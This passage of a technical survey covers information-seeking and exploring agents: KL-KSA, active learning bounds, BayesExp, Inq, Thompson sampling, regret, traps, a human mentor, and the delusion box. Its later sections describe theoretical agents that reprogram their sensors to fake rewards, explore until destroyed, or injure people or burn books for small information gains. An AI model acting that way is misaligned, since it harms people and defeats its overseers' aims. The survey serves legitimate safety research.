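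A planned solution takes 11 tests, because the agent can read the switch and then all the digits. But a greedy agent that values only information about the number expects no gain from reading the switch, which reveals nothing about the number by itself. It also expects no gain from reading a digit, because without the switch, the digit is equally likely to be right or reversed. Only a guess has a positive expected gain, so the greedy agent guesses one number after another and needs more than 500 tests on average. This problem lacks diminishing returns, because reading the switch raises the value of a digit from 0 bits to 1 bit.

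A greedy version of KL-KSA would solve this problem in 11 tests. It counts the switch as part of the environment, so reading the switch is worth 1 bit. In other cases, valuing all knowledge equally can waste tests. Suppose there are 1,024 theories, each with a test that shows whether it is true, and the experimenter only wants to know whether theory 1,024 is true. One test answers this question, but a greedy method that tries to identify the true theory gives all 1,024 tests the same value and may need hundreds to answer it.

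Golovin and colleagues count pairs of theories that give different answers to the question of interest, and choose the test that eliminates the most weight in such pairs. They also compared methods in simulations with noisy answers, where the task was to find out which of four economic theories described a person's choices between lotteries. Choosing the test with the most uncertain outcome, as the Shannon agent would, did worse than choosing tests at random, while maximizing information gain did better. A method based on their pair count did better still when the theories had fixed parameters, but lost this advantage when the parameters were uncertain.

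None of these guarantees covers actions that change which tests are possible later, such as unlocking the cabinet in the earlier example. *Learning controllable dynamics through informative exploration* (2025) reports that planning methods explored unknown environments better than greedy ones. Golovin and Krause show that without diminishing returns, even an approximately optimal plan can be extremely hard to find.

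Some reported savings are in computation rather than observations. In *Entropy-Based Search Algorithm for Experimental Design*, Malakar and Knuth (2010) simulated a robot arm that locates a bright circle by measuring brightness at chosen points. Their algorithm found the most informative next point by evaluating 855 of 3,721 candidates, which saved 77 percent of the computation for choosing a measurement. This figure does not show that the robot needed fewer measurements.

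### Smaller gains on real data

Recent tests on real data show much smaller advantages than binary search offers. In *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning*, Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi (2025) found that active learning improved performance by only 1 to 4 percent over random sampling when labels were scarce. Training on altered copies of the labeled examples, or on unlabeled examples as well, improved performance by up to 60 percent. Active learning still helped when combined with these methods, so Werner and colleagues recommend it as a final step rather than the main answer to a lack of labels.

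In *Stable AGN/SFG classification with minimal labels* (2026), a program sorted galaxies into those with active nuclei and those that mainly form stars. With 100 labels, active learning averaged an F1 score of 0.928 over 1,000 runs, compared with 0.899 for random sampling. F1 combines two measures of accuracy. Active learning closed about 29 percent of the gap between random sampling and a perfect score of 1. It was also more reliable, with a worst run of 0.914 compared with 0.869.

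Both comparisons fix the number of labels and measure the improvement in performance. They do not show how many more labels for randomly chosen examples would have produced the same result. That number can be large even when the difference in performance is small, because a passive learner whose performance has almost stopped improving may need several times as many labels to gain another 3 percent.

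The advantage can also disappear if the learner eventually sees all the useful examples. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) compared active and passive ways of choosing which of a detector's results a person should check. The two methods ended with statistically indistinguishable accuracy for all 15 object categories. The budget let the person correct all the available errors with either method. Active selection was clearly faster only for metal nuts, where it reached its best performance after 4 rounds instead of 9.

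### What decides the saving

For problems without noise, Dasgupta uses the splitting index ρ to measure how well the available tests can separate hypotheses. Among the pairs of hypotheses that still differ by more than the permitted error, ρ is the fraction in which a good test is sure to rule out at least one member. An active learner needs at least about 1/ρ labels and, apart from logarithmic factors, at most about d/ρ. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the hypotheses can label in every possible way.

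For thresholds, ρ is 1/2, because a test can always break up half of the pairs. For hypotheses like the single marble in a row of boxes, ρ is about ε, so active learning has no substantial advantage. For intervals that cover more than 4ε of the examples, ρ is at least 1/32 once the learner has found roughly where the interval is, so the exponential saving returns.

Hanneke and Yang (2014), in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, found that a single number, the star number, describes the worst case when there is little or no noise. It is the size of the largest set of examples for which some hypothesis has, for each example, a rival that differs from it on that example and no other in the set. For the marble counts, the star number is 2, because a count of 700 differs from 699 at one setting and from 701 at another. For the 1,024 boxes it is more than a thousand, and for intervals on a continuous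 line it is infinite. If the star number is large, the learner may have to check the rivals one by one.

Active learning can still help in such classes. Hanneke (2012) proves in *Activized Learning* that, without noise, any passive learning algorithm for a class of finite VC dimension can be turned into an active one that eventually needs fewer labels for all nontrivial targets. Dasgupta's worst case uses a narrower interval whenever the permitted error shrinks, whereas Hanneke keeps the interval fixed, so a learner seeking ever greater accuracy eventually finds the interval and can search for its ends.

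Noise makes the structure of the class less important. Hanneke and Yang show that when noise is high, all classes with the same VC dimension need roughly the same number of labels in the worst case. The learner then needs many labels just to average out the noise. Their algorithm accounts for the noise at each point, so it doesn't waste too many queries on points whose labels are almost random.

Often no hypothesis on the list is completely right. Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, proves that active learning still has an advantage for every hypothesis class, which had been an open question for about two decades. The main term in the number of labels it needs is the passive-learning term multiplied by a factor proportional to the error rate of the best hypothesis, so the advantage shrinks as that error rate rises. If the best hypothesis is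 wrong 5 percent of the time, the saving is roughly twentyfold, up to a constant.

These results come from restricted settings, and none is a theorem about KL-KSA in the class of all computable environments. In active learning, asking for one label does not change the others or make a later question impossible. The causal results assume exact answers, and L* depends on a teacher. None of these counts reflects how long each experiment takes, which may be a second or a year.

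The lower limits still apply to KL-KSA if its world contains one of these problems. With yes/no percepts, it cannot identify one of 1,024 equally probable theories in fewer than 10 steps on average, and it needs about half a million attempts to open the lock by itself. The guarantees of fast learning apply only in special cases. If KL-KSA has a finite list of hypotheses, a fixed set of noiseless yes/no tests and a horizon of one step, it makes the same choices as Dasgupta's greedy learner and has the same logarithmic bound. With longer horizons, it maximizes the total information it expects to gain within the horizon, which is not the same as minimizing the number of tests it needs to find the truth.

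## Combining information-seeking with rewards

KL-KSA learns what its actions would lead to, but it has no task in which to use that knowledge. An agent with a task usually loses reward while it experiments. AIXI explores only when it expects to make up the lost reward later, so it can stop exploring too soon. Later agents keep AIXI's reward-seeking policy and add experiments that AIXI would not choose.

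The simplest addition is an occasional random action, but *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) notes that such strategies are asymptotically optimal only in a much more restricted set of environments. Suppose a better reward requires 20 particular actions in a row, and at each step the reward-seeking policy prefers the other of two available actions. An agent that acts at random 1 percent of the time completes the sequence with a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶ per attempt. To complete it in a reasonable time, the agent needs to plan its exploration.

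### BayesExp

Lattimore defined BayesExp in 2013 by combining AIXI with KL-KSA. The agent has a threshold ε that falls towards zero as it gets older. Leike gives the algorithm, which repeats the following steps:

1. Calculate the expected information gain of the best information-seeking plan over one effective horizon.
2. If the gain is above the threshold, follow that plan for the entire horizon.
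3. Otherwise, take a single step of the reward-seeking policy.

The threshold ε also sets the length of the horizon, which must cover all but a fraction ε of the discounted value. As ε falls, the agent explores for smaller gains, and each period of exploration lasts longer.

BayesExp ignores reward when deciding whether to explore. In the earlier example with a known option that pays 0.6 and an unknown one that pays 1 with probability 0.1, AIXI with a discount factor of 0.9 never tries the unknown option. BayesExp with a threshold of 0.1 tries it immediately, because a try yields 0.47 bits of information. The first try reveals what the option pays, but BayesExp is committed to exploring for 22 steps and learns nothing in the other 21.

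BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable stochastic environments if the horizon does not shrink with age and its length divided by the threshold grows more slowly than time. Leike and Hutter outline the proof in three parts. First, the agent seeks reward only when no plan offers much information. Its predictions for every plan are then nearly right, so the best policy under the mixture is nearly optimal in the true environment. Second, the share of steps spent exploring shrinks to zero. Third, the average loss also shrinks to zero, because large losses occur only around the exploration phases.

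The second part is explained by the bound on total expected information gain from the convergence proof for KL-KSA. With two equally probable hypotheses, the agent can expect to gain at most 2 bits in total under the true environment. Each exploration phase up to step t had an expected gain above ε, the threshold at step t, so the expected number of these phases is at most 2/ε. The table shows the resulting limits for a discount factor of 0.9 and a threshold of 1/√t.

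| Step t | Threshold, in bits | Longest phase so far, in steps | Most phases on average | Largest share of steps spent exploring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 44 | 200 | 88% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 66 | 2,000 | 13% |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0001 | 88 | 20,000 | 1.8% |

These are worst-case limits, and two simple hypotheses would rarely take so long to separate. The threshold has to fall slowly enough for the limit to be useful. If it were 1/t, the limit would be 2t phases by step t, which would not restrict the agent at all.

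Such a threshold exists whenever the effective horizon grows more slowly than time. A constant discount factor meets this condition. But if a reward at step t has weight 1/t², an agent at step 1,000 must look about 9,000 steps ahead to cover 90 percent of the remaining value. One exploration phase of that length would take up 90 percent of the agent's first 10,000 steps. Skipping such phases doesn't help, because a path to a better reward may have opened since the last one, and finding it may take a full horizon. Lattimore proved that no deterministic policy can be weakly optimal in all computable environments when the horizon grows in proportion to time.

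BayesExp relies on exactly optimal policies. Leike and Hutter expect that no ordinary program can approach it, but they construct a version that one can. At step t, this version's reward-seeking policy is within 2⁻ᵗ of the optimum, and its information-seeking policy is within half the threshold. Because both errors shrink to zero, the agent is still weakly optimal.

### Inq

BayesExp can't be strongly optimal, because its value drops each time it commits to another long exploration phase. A strongly optimal agent has to keep looking for changes in its world, but the reward it expects to lose must eventually stay small. No deterministic policy can do this in all computable environments, but a randomized one can. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t. It never stops exploring, even though the probability approaches zero. On average, it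 explores about 14 times in the first million steps and 0.7 times in the second million.

Inq, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, ties this probability to what the agent expects to learn. For every length m, it finds the m-step plan with the highest expected information gain, which Cohen and colleagues call an expedition. At each step, it follows a given m-step expedition with probability

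ρ = min { 1 / (m²(m + 1)), η · (expected information gain of the expedition) },

where η is a constant that sets how readily the agent explores. With the remaining probability, it takes the reward-seeking action. The choice includes expeditions that started up to m − 1 steps ago. There are therefore at most m expeditions of length m to choose from, with a combined probability of at most 1/(m(m + 1)). For lengths 1, 2 and 3, this is 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12, and over all lengths the limits add up to exactly 1.

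Inq decides again at each step whether to continue an expedition, so it completes an m-step expedition with probability at least ρᵐ. For three steps, ρ is at most 1/36, so ρ³ is at most about 1 in 47,000. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this may seem inefficient, but an agent locked into long expeditions would repeatedly lose most of its value, as BayesExp does.

They prove that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable stochastic environments if its horizon is bounded. The proof starts from the same information budget. If η is 1 and Inq keeps the probability ρ of a one-step expedition at 0.01, the expedition's expected information gain must be at least 0.01 bits, so Inq gains at least 0.0001 bits per step on average. A budget of 2 bits would then last at most 20,000 steps. For an m-step expedition, the average gain per start is at least ρᵐ · ρ/η, which is much smaller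 but still positive. The probability of every expedition must therefore approach zero, which requires its expected information gain to approach zero too.

As with KL-KSA, Inq's predictions therefore become accurate for every plan of a fixed length, so the policy that maximizes expected reward under the mixture becomes close in value to the best policy in the true environment. Inq follows this policy over any fixed number of steps with a probability that approaches 1, so its value also approaches the best possible value.

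This guarantee requires ideal computation, because no computable policy, random or not, is strongly optimal in all computable environments. The guarantee also gives no time by which the agent must be close to the optimum, and neither do the theorems for KL-KSA.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, proposed by William Thompson in 1933, explores without calculating information gain. The agent draws one hypothesis at random according to its current weights, then acts for one effective horizon as if that hypothesis were true. It updates its weights and draws again.

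Leike explains why this usually leads to learning. If the drawn hypothesis predicts more reward than the world provides, it loses weight when the rewards fall short. If it predicts less reward than the agent could get, its policy may produce exactly the rewards it predicts, and the agent learns nothing. But the agent sometimes draws a better hypothesis, and the higher rewards are then evidence against the pessimistic one.

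Leike proves that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, meaning that the expected gap between its value and the best possible value shrinks to zero. This allows the agent to make serious mistakes infinitely often, as long as they become less and less likely. Unlike the theorem for BayesExp, this result needs no condition on the horizon. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* and Cohen and colleagues call Thompson sampling weakly optimal, but Leike leaves open whether it is weakly optimal, and shows that optimality in mean and weak optimality do not generally imply each other.

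Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal. In Leike's counterexample, a safe action gives a reward of 0.5 per step. Under the rival hypotheses, taking two exploratory actions in a row after some step k opens a path to a reward of 1. If no path ever opens, the best policy after one exploratory action is to turn back, but the agent takes the second because it is still following the hypothesis it sampled. With a discount factor of 0.9, this reduces its value by at least 0.045. The loss recurs infinitely often because there are always hypotheses in which the path has yet to open.

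Testing one hypothesis at a time can also be slow. Suppose one lever gives a reward of 0.95, one of 100 others gives 1, and the rest give nothing. Every hypothesis recommends a different lever, so Thompson sampling tries about 50 of them before it finds the best one. In Leike's analysis of this kind of problem, an agent that maximizes expected reward over 100 steps pulls the known lever every time and loses 5 in total, while Thompson sampling loses about 50.

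Now suppose a sign in the next room names the best lever, and reading it takes one step without reward. Thompson sampling never reads the sign, because reading it isn't optimal under any single hypothesis. An agent that knew which lever was best would have no reason to read it. BayesExp reads it as long as its threshold is below 6.64 bits, the information needed to identify one lever among 100.

### Regret and two rates of learning

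Asymptotic optimality does not account for the reward an agent loses while it learns. Regret is the total reward an agent is expected to lose compared with an agent that knows the environment and follows the best policy. If regret grows in proportion to time, the average loss per step stays constant, but if it grows more slowly, the average loss shrinks to zero. For example, if regret grows as the square root of time, the agent loses only twice as much in four times as many steps.

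An agent can have low regret without being strongly optimal. Suppose an agent chooses between a lever that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives 0, and pulls the worse lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Its regret after a million steps is only 20, but Leike points out that it is not strongly optimal, because with a discount factor of 0.9 its value is at least 0.1 below the optimum at each of these steps. He also proves that optimality in mean implies regret that grows more slowly than time, provided the agent can always recover from its mistakes and its discount function meets some further conditions. No agent can guarantee such slow growth in all computable environments, because some mistakes are permanent.

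Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which an agent chooses actions by a combined score for expected reward and expected information. The score needs a relative weight for the two, which the theory does not specify. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (Kandemir and Çelikok, 2026) compares information gain with other methods of exploration in worlds that have finitely many states and restart after every episode.

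After N visits to a state and action, the information gain from another visit falls in proportion to 1/N, while the error in the estimated value falls only in proportion to 1/√N. At N = 100, 1/N is 0.01 and 1/√N is 0.1. The difference matters for exploration bonuses because early results can make a good action look worse than it is. The bonus must then be large enough to make up for the underestimate, or the agent will not try the action again.

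An action that pays 1 about half the time, and otherwise 0, gives these approximate values:

| Tries N | Typical error in the estimated payoff | Information gain of one more try, in bits | Square root of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.0072 | 0.085 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.000072 | 0.0085 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 0.00000072 | 0.00085 |

Suppose this action's true average reward is 0.55 and another action's is known to be 0.5. There is about a 3 percent chance that the first action gives a reward 45 times or fewer in 100 tries. If it does so 45 times, its estimated value is 0.45. Adding the information gain as a bonus raises this to 0.457, so the agent chooses the known action. Because the agent gets no more data on the better action, that action's estimate and bonus stay the same, and the agent keeps choosing the worse one. It loses 0.05 per episode on average, or 50,000 over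 a million episodes.

A larger weight on information gain would prevent this mistake. For any fixed weight, however, Kandemir and Çelikok construct a world with four states, two actions and two steps per episode in which the same problem occurs. With probability at least 1/24, the agent takes the best action only a limited number of times, however long it runs, so its expected regret is linear in the number of episodes. Standard active inference also has linear regret, because it chooses its actions partly at random and never reduces this randomness, so it keeps making mistakes at a constant rate.

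An agent can have linear regret even when it chooses well given its prior beliefs. According to Kandemir and Çelikok, Kolter and Ng showed in 2009 that a bonus proportional to 1/N comes close to maximizing expected reward under the agent's prior. Like AIXI, however, an agent that uses this bonus may never discover the best action.

BayesExp and Inq do not get locked out in this way, because they never add information to reward. BayesExp tries the neglected action again once its threshold falls below 0.0072 bits. Inq, with η = 1, chooses it as a one-step expedition about once in 140 steps, assuming no other action is more informative.

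### The square root repair

Taking the square root of the information gain makes the bonus shrink at the right rate. In the example, this bonus raises the estimate from 0.45 to 0.535, so the agent tries the better action again. Kandemir and Çelikok also multiply the bonus by the range of possible future values and by a slowly growing factor that accounts for rarer runs of bad luck. They call the result calibrated active inference and prove that its regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of steps. A power below one half would make the agent explore too much. With the fourth root, regret in some worlds grows at least as fast as the number of episodes to the power 3/4.

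The repair brings no advantage when the reward is fixed. Kandemir and Çelikok compare it with Bayes-UCBVI, whose bonus depends on the uncertainty about an action's value. Their upper limit on regret is larger for calibrated active inference by a factor of the square root of the number of states that can follow an action, which is 10 if an action can lead to 100 rooms. The difference in actual regret could be smaller. Information gain measures uncertainty about the probabilities of all 100 rooms, although the agent may only need to know how often it reaches one of the few that contain a reward.

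Li, Parashar and colleagues (2026) reach a more favorable result in *Curiosity is Knowledge* by letting the weight on information change. The weight must be at least the ratio of expected loss to expected information gain for some available action. This minimum rises as information becomes scarce. If the expected loss falls as 1/√N and the information gain as 1/N, the ratio grows as √N, from 10 at N = 100 to 100 at N = 10,000. Any fixed weight would eventually be too small, so the result is compatible with the failure of fixed weights.

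Under this condition, Li and colleagues bound the regret of an agent that is optimizing an unknown smooth function. They also bound the number of steps the agent needs to learn which of several hypotheses is true. This second bound is proportional to the largest weight used, so too much curiosity makes it looser. The bound also assumes that the experiments the agent chooses keep distinguishing the true hypothesis from the others, which is part of what one would want such a theorem to prove.

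### Goals chosen from the agent's data

Information gain has an advantage when the reward changes in response to what the agent has seen. Suppose an action leads to one of 1,000 equally likely rooms, and the agent has tried it 500 times and seen about 390 of them. If someone had chosen 610 rooms in advance and offered a reward of 1 for reaching any of them, the agent could estimate the action's value from its records with a typical error of 0.02. But if that person looks at the records first and chooses the 610 rooms the agent has never seen, the agent's estimate is 0, while the true value is 0.61.

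Bayes-UCBVI's bonus is reliable for any goal fixed in advance, but not for a goal chosen to exploit gaps in the algorithm's data. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that with such a goal, its regret over K episodes can grow almost linearly, as K/ln K. If calibrated active inference starts with a uniform prior over the next state, its regret still grows roughly as √K. Its bonus covers errors in all the transition probabilities at once, so it is large enough for any goal. For a million episodes, K/ln K is about 72,000 and √K is 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

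Older methods provide the same protection without calculating information. They use visit counts to limit the total error in the transition probabilities, which is essentially equivalent to using calibrated information gain. Calibrated information gain is better only than methods whose bonus is specific to one value function.

Preparing for every goal can increase an agent's regret. Kandemir and Çelikok show that, in one family of worlds with S states, adaptive goals increase any agent's regret by a factor of about S^(1/4), ignoring logarithms. For agents that do not use past goals as evidence about the world, including those based on active inference, the factor is √S. With 10,000 states, these factors are 10 and 100. Past goals can be evidence because whoever chose them may have known something about the world.

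An agent that sets its own goals from its experience may act as the adversary in these proofs by choosing goals for which its estimates happen to be wrong.

### What this means for an agent without rewards

KL-KSA has no reward, so regret in this sense is undefined for it and the lockout result does not apply. Lockout occurs because the bonus shrinks while the reward it is weighed against stays the same. KL-KSA weighs information only against other information. If it has tossed one coin 100 times and another 10,000 times, one more toss yields about 0.0072 bits for the first coin and 0.000072 bits for the second. Both amounts are tiny, but the agent still prefers the first coin.

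Taking the square root would not change this choice, but it could make longer plans worse. In the earlier locked-cabinet example, KL-KSA unlocks the cabinet because that plan yields 1 bit, which is more than two ordinary tests yield together. With square roots, the plan is still worth 1, but the two tests are worth √0.531 + √0.211 = 1.188, so the agent leaves the cabinet locked and learns less.

The two rates matter if someone later gives the agent a task. After 100 tries of the action in the table, one more try offers less than a hundredth of a bit of information, but the estimated payoff is still typically off by 0.05. That error may be enough to make the agent choose the wrong action.

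Preparing for any possible task also takes longer than preparing for a known list of tasks. In research on reward-free exploration, which Kandemir and Çelikok review, an agent explores first and receives its reward function afterwards. The number of episodes it needs grows with the square of the number of states if the reward can be anything, but only in proportion to the number of states if the reward comes from a list of limited size fixed in advance. *Pragmatic Curiosity* (2026) describes seeking knowledge without goals as "aimless information gathering". That criticism is fair when the task is known, but broad exploration is useful when the task is not yet known.

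These regret results assume a world that restarts and states that the agent can visit many times, and none of them is a theorem about KL-KSA in Hutter's general setting. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a chatbot, whose conversations never return to the same state. If a state is the entire history, the visit count N is never more than 1, so there are no repeat visits for a count-based bonus to use. Expected information gain is still defined in this case, because one hypothesis can connect what happens in different states.

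## Traps, self-deception and irreversible experiments

In general environments, an experiment may end all learning. Orseau and colleagues show that KL-KSA avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, even though traps are not part of its definition. In the worst trap, all hypotheses predict the same percepts whatever the agent does, so the expected information gain of every later action is zero. An agent that entered it would give up everything it could have learned elsewhere.

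Orseau told MIRI that an agent that valued accurate predictions instead of information might jump into a trap, because its observations there would never vary and its predictions would be perfect. KL-KSA gives this jump no value, because it learns nothing from percepts it can already predict.

### Opening the door last

But entering a trap can be informative. Suppose opening a door yields 1 bit of information and then ends all learning, while staying outside and experimenting yields 0.5 bits per step for 10 steps.

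| Plan | Bits from outside | Bits from the door | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the door immediately | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Experiment for 5 steps, then open it | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| Experiment for 10 steps, then open it | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Experiment for 10 steps and never open it | 5 | 0 | 5 |

If KL-KSA looks at least 11 steps ahead and does not discount later gains, it chooses the plan worth 6 bits. It therefore postpones the irreversible experiment but still performs it. After the tenth step, only the door can provide more information, so the agent gains nothing by preserving its ability to learn.

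A greedy agent opens the door immediately, because 1 bit is more than 0.5, and loses the other 5 bits. Discounting can have the same effect. With a discount factor γ, experimenting for one step and then opening the door is worth 0.5 + γ, so the agent waits only if γ is above 0.5.

Even a patient agent can give up much more information than it gains. Suppose the experiments outside yield 0.009 bits per step for 10,000 steps, or 90 bits in total. With a discount factor of 0.99, they are worth only about 0.9 bits now, so the agent gives them up and opens the door to gain 1 bit.

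A trap that reveals nothing as the agent enters has an expected information gain of 0 bits. KL-KSA avoids it as long as some other plan has a positive expected gain. Once there is nothing left to learn anywhere, every plan has an expected gain of zero, and the agent is indifferent between entering the trap and staying out.

### Two doors, one of them a trap

The agent may not know which action leads to the trap. Suppose one of two doors leads to a room with 10 bits of information and the other to a trap, and the agent assigns a weight of 0.5 to each possibility. The agent can enter only one door. Entering it shows which door leads to the trap, which is worth 1 bit, and gives the agent an even chance of 10 more bits. The expected total is 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6 bits.

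Now suppose the agent can knock first, and the echo identifies the trap correctly nine times in ten. The knock yields 0.531 bits. Opening the door that sounds safe then yields the remaining 0.469 bits about which door is the trap, and leads to the room with probability 0.9. The plan is worth 0.531 + 0.469 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 bits, so KL-KSA knocks. Opening a door without knocking would also reveal which one is the trap, so the 4-bit advantage comes entirely from a better chance of reaching the room. A greedy agent would not knock, because opening a door yields more information in the next step.

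KL-KSA is careful only to the extent that caution increases its expected information gain. If it had to choose between a safe room with 50 bits and a door with a 90 percent chance of a trap and a 10 percent chance of 1,000 bits, it would choose the door, because the expected gain is at least 100 bits. And if all its hypotheses wrongly predicted that a trap was safe, it would expect to learn nothing by checking.

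### Exploring until destruction

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter, who also designed Inq, study the danger of exploration for reward-seeking agents. They prove that, under one condition on the true environment, any agent that is asymptotically optimal in all computable environments will, with probability one, eventually be destroyed or incapacitated.

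The meaning of destruction is deliberately left open. It could mean that all future rewards are zero, that the agent's actions no longer affect its percepts, or even that a particular person who read the history would probably call the agent destroyed. The theorem holds for any of these definitions because it applies to every event.

An event is accessible infinitely often if the agent keeps returning to some recognizable situation in which a fixed computable policy would cause the event within a fixed number of steps, with at least some fixed probability. Otherwise the event becomes inaccessible. For a strongly asymptotically optimal agent, every event either happens or becomes inaccessible. Cohen, Catt and Hutter call an agent incapacitated if its own destruction becomes inaccessible. The word would not suit a chess program, which could never destroy itself. But since even a pen can be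 dangerous, a person or an autopilot would have to lose a great many abilities before self-destruction became impossible.

The No Heaven Assumption about the environment is that the value the agent can achieve does not keep approaching its maximum of 1. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but not for nearly all of its effective horizon.

The proof first shows that the agent must try everything. Suppose a lamp lights up again and again, and the agent responds by pressing a certain button five times but never a sixth. A second environment is identical to the true one until the sixth press, after which it gives a reward of 1 forever. The agent receives the same percepts in both environments, so it never makes the sixth press in the second one either. Its value there stays well below 1, although one press would raise it to 1, and this contradicts the agent's asymptotic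 optimality. For longer plans, the proof adds one step at a time, so that there is always a moment when a single action would bring the permanent reward.

The agent therefore carries out every computable plan of any fixed length infinitely often, in every recognizable situation that keeps recurring. If one of these plans has a 1 percent chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent has a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 attempts, a 0.004 percent chance of surviving 1,000, and zero probability of surviving forever.

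For weakly optimal agents, the theorem covers only situations that make up a positive share of all steps. Researchers already knew that agents designed for slowly growing regret fall into traps if there are any. Asymptotic optimality is a much weaker standard because it ignores losses from past mistakes, but agents that meet it also fall into traps.

### Which agents the theorem covers

The theorem covers Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq. Cohen, Catt and Hutter state that it holds for these three even without the No Heaven Assumption. It does not apply to AIXI, because AIXI is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring.

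The theorem does not cover KL-KSA, which appears in the paper only as the model for how BayesExp and Inq explore. The proof depends on the possibility of a reward of 1 forever, which has no influence on KL-KSA because it does not use rewards. KL-KSA may still run a dangerous experiment once it has used up the safe ones.

One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from a great enough height. He never tried it, though it bothered him that he could not settle the question. If KL-KSA gave flying a probability of one in a million, it would expect to gain about 0.00002 bits from the jump. An undiscounted KL-KSA would jump even for that small gain once no other plan offered as much.

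One response to the theorem is that asymptotic optimality was the wrong goal. A comment in the online discussion *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* suggests comparing an agent with the best of a class of strategies too simple to have the right answer built in. Cohen, Catt and Hutter also consider asymptotic optimality undesirable in dangerous worlds, and think it reasonable for AIXI to stop exploring. However, an agent with a dogmatic prior can stop far too early, so some other guarantee has to replace asymptotic optimality.

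### Leaving exploration to a mentor

Their replacement is Mentee, an agent that never explores by itself. At each step, it either takes the action with the highest expected reward or lets a mentor, who may be human, choose. It has hypotheses about the environment and the mentor's policy. The more it expects to learn about both by following the mentor for various numbers of steps, the more likely it is to hand over control.

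As with Inq's exploration, Mentee's probability of deferring to the mentor goes to zero because its information budget is finite. By the time it rarely defers, Mentee can accurately predict the results of the mentor's policy, so it would recognize if its own policy did worse and change its behavior. With a bounded horizon, Mentee's value therefore at least matches the mentor's in the long run, and may exceed it.

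The mentor doesn't have to be an expert at earning rewards, but has to be someone who can be trusted not to cause a disaster, such as a pilot if the task is flying. A mentor who could only veto the agent's actions might miss some dangers. The mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and fail to recognize the danger when the agent starts on it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter say that if the mentor could recognize every danger, it would be better to let the mentor veto dangerous actions and leave the rest to the agent.

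Mentee is safe only in how it explores. It may still generalize badly from what it has seen and destroy itself while pursuing reward. It is also not guaranteed to find rewards that the mentor never approaches. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a related agent that relies on an advisor both to learn its reward function and to avoid traps. That agent is guaranteed most of the available value in the limit of long-term planning, but only under an assumption about the advisor that the post calls quite strong, although the advisor does not have to be fully optimal.

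Cohen, Catt and Hutter compare this kind of help to parenting. Parents try to arrange a child's surroundings so that exploring may break an arm but not a neck, until the child knows enough to judge which unknown dangers to leave alone.

### The delusion box

An agent can also stop learning about the world while its body and program remain intact. Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) describes a hypothetical delusion box that sits between the world and the agent's sensors. Each action has two parts, one that affects the world and one that programs the box. The box runs this program on each percept from the world and passes the result to the agent. The initial program changes nothing, but the agent could replace it with one that always shows a marble and a reward of 1.

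A reward-seeking agent does this once it is confident enough that the box exists. Suppose it assigns probability P to the box existing and would earn an average reward of 0.6 without using it. Using the box is worth at least P, and not using it is worth at most 0.6P + (1 − P). The agent therefore switches to the box by the time P exceeds 1/(2 − 0.6), or about 0.71.

Ring and Orseau argue that two other agents do the same. One has to observe a particular goal, and each step of delay halves its utility. If reaching the goal in the world takes 10 steps and faking the observations takes 2, the agent uses the box once P exceeds 2^(2 − 10), or about 0.4 percent. The other agent earns utility for correct predictions, so it programs the box to show an endless, simple pattern.

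Their fourth agent is Orseau's early knowledge-seeker, the Square agent, which tries to refute as much of its prior weight as possible. Once it believes the box works, its remaining hypotheses all predict the same display from a program it writes itself. That display would refute none of them, so the agent has to observe the world to learn more. Orseau explained to MIRI that an agent cannot fake knowledge because it already knows what it would be adding. He thought, but was not certain, that knowledge-seeking might be the only nontrivial utility function with this property.

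The formula for expected information gain leads to the same conclusion for KL-KSA. In the locked-box example, a shake yields 0.28 bits if the rattle or silence reaches the agent unchanged. If the agent has programmed the delusion box to show a marble, both hypotheses predict that image with certainty, and the gain is zero. No fixed program can make a percept more informative than the original. The agent may still use the delusion box a few times to find out how it works.

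Ring and Orseau present these results as arguments, not theorems. Their knowledge-seeker plans with the true environment, and they expect a version that has to learn the environment to behave similarly. They also assume that their agents have unlimited computing power. A real machine's computing power is limited, so a box that printed digits of π could keep producing outputs the machine had not predicted, while providing no information about the world.

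A more serious objection is that the early agent is attracted to noise. If the delusion box could toss coins, the agent might watch them forever, and Orseau later acknowledged to MIRI that one could well call this addiction self-delusion. KL-KSA is not attracted to noise.

Researchers have also proposed protections against self-deception other than knowledge-seeking. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends defining the utility function on the agent's model of the world instead of on its percepts. An agent that cares whether a marble is really in the box gains nothing from a picture of one. This works only if the model is accurate, but the paper argues that an agent with an inaccurate model has simpler ways to fail, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. Everitt and Hutter (2016) constrain an agent's beliefs to keep it from manipulating its reward,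 so nobody has to list the forbidden actions.

### What the agent has no reason to protect

KL-KSA does not deceive itself about the world, but its objective does not penalize harm. If a harmless test yields 0.50 bits of information and a test that injures someone yields 0.53 bits, it chooses the harmful one, unless the injury would reduce the information it can gain later.

The prospect of later information gives the agent some reason to be careful. It would not burn a library of unread books to see how paper burns, because it could learn more by reading them. But as with the door, this protection lasts only while there is something left to learn. Once the agent has read all the books and can remember them, it loses no information by burning them, so it will do so if it expects to gain even 0.01 bits from the fire and has no better option.

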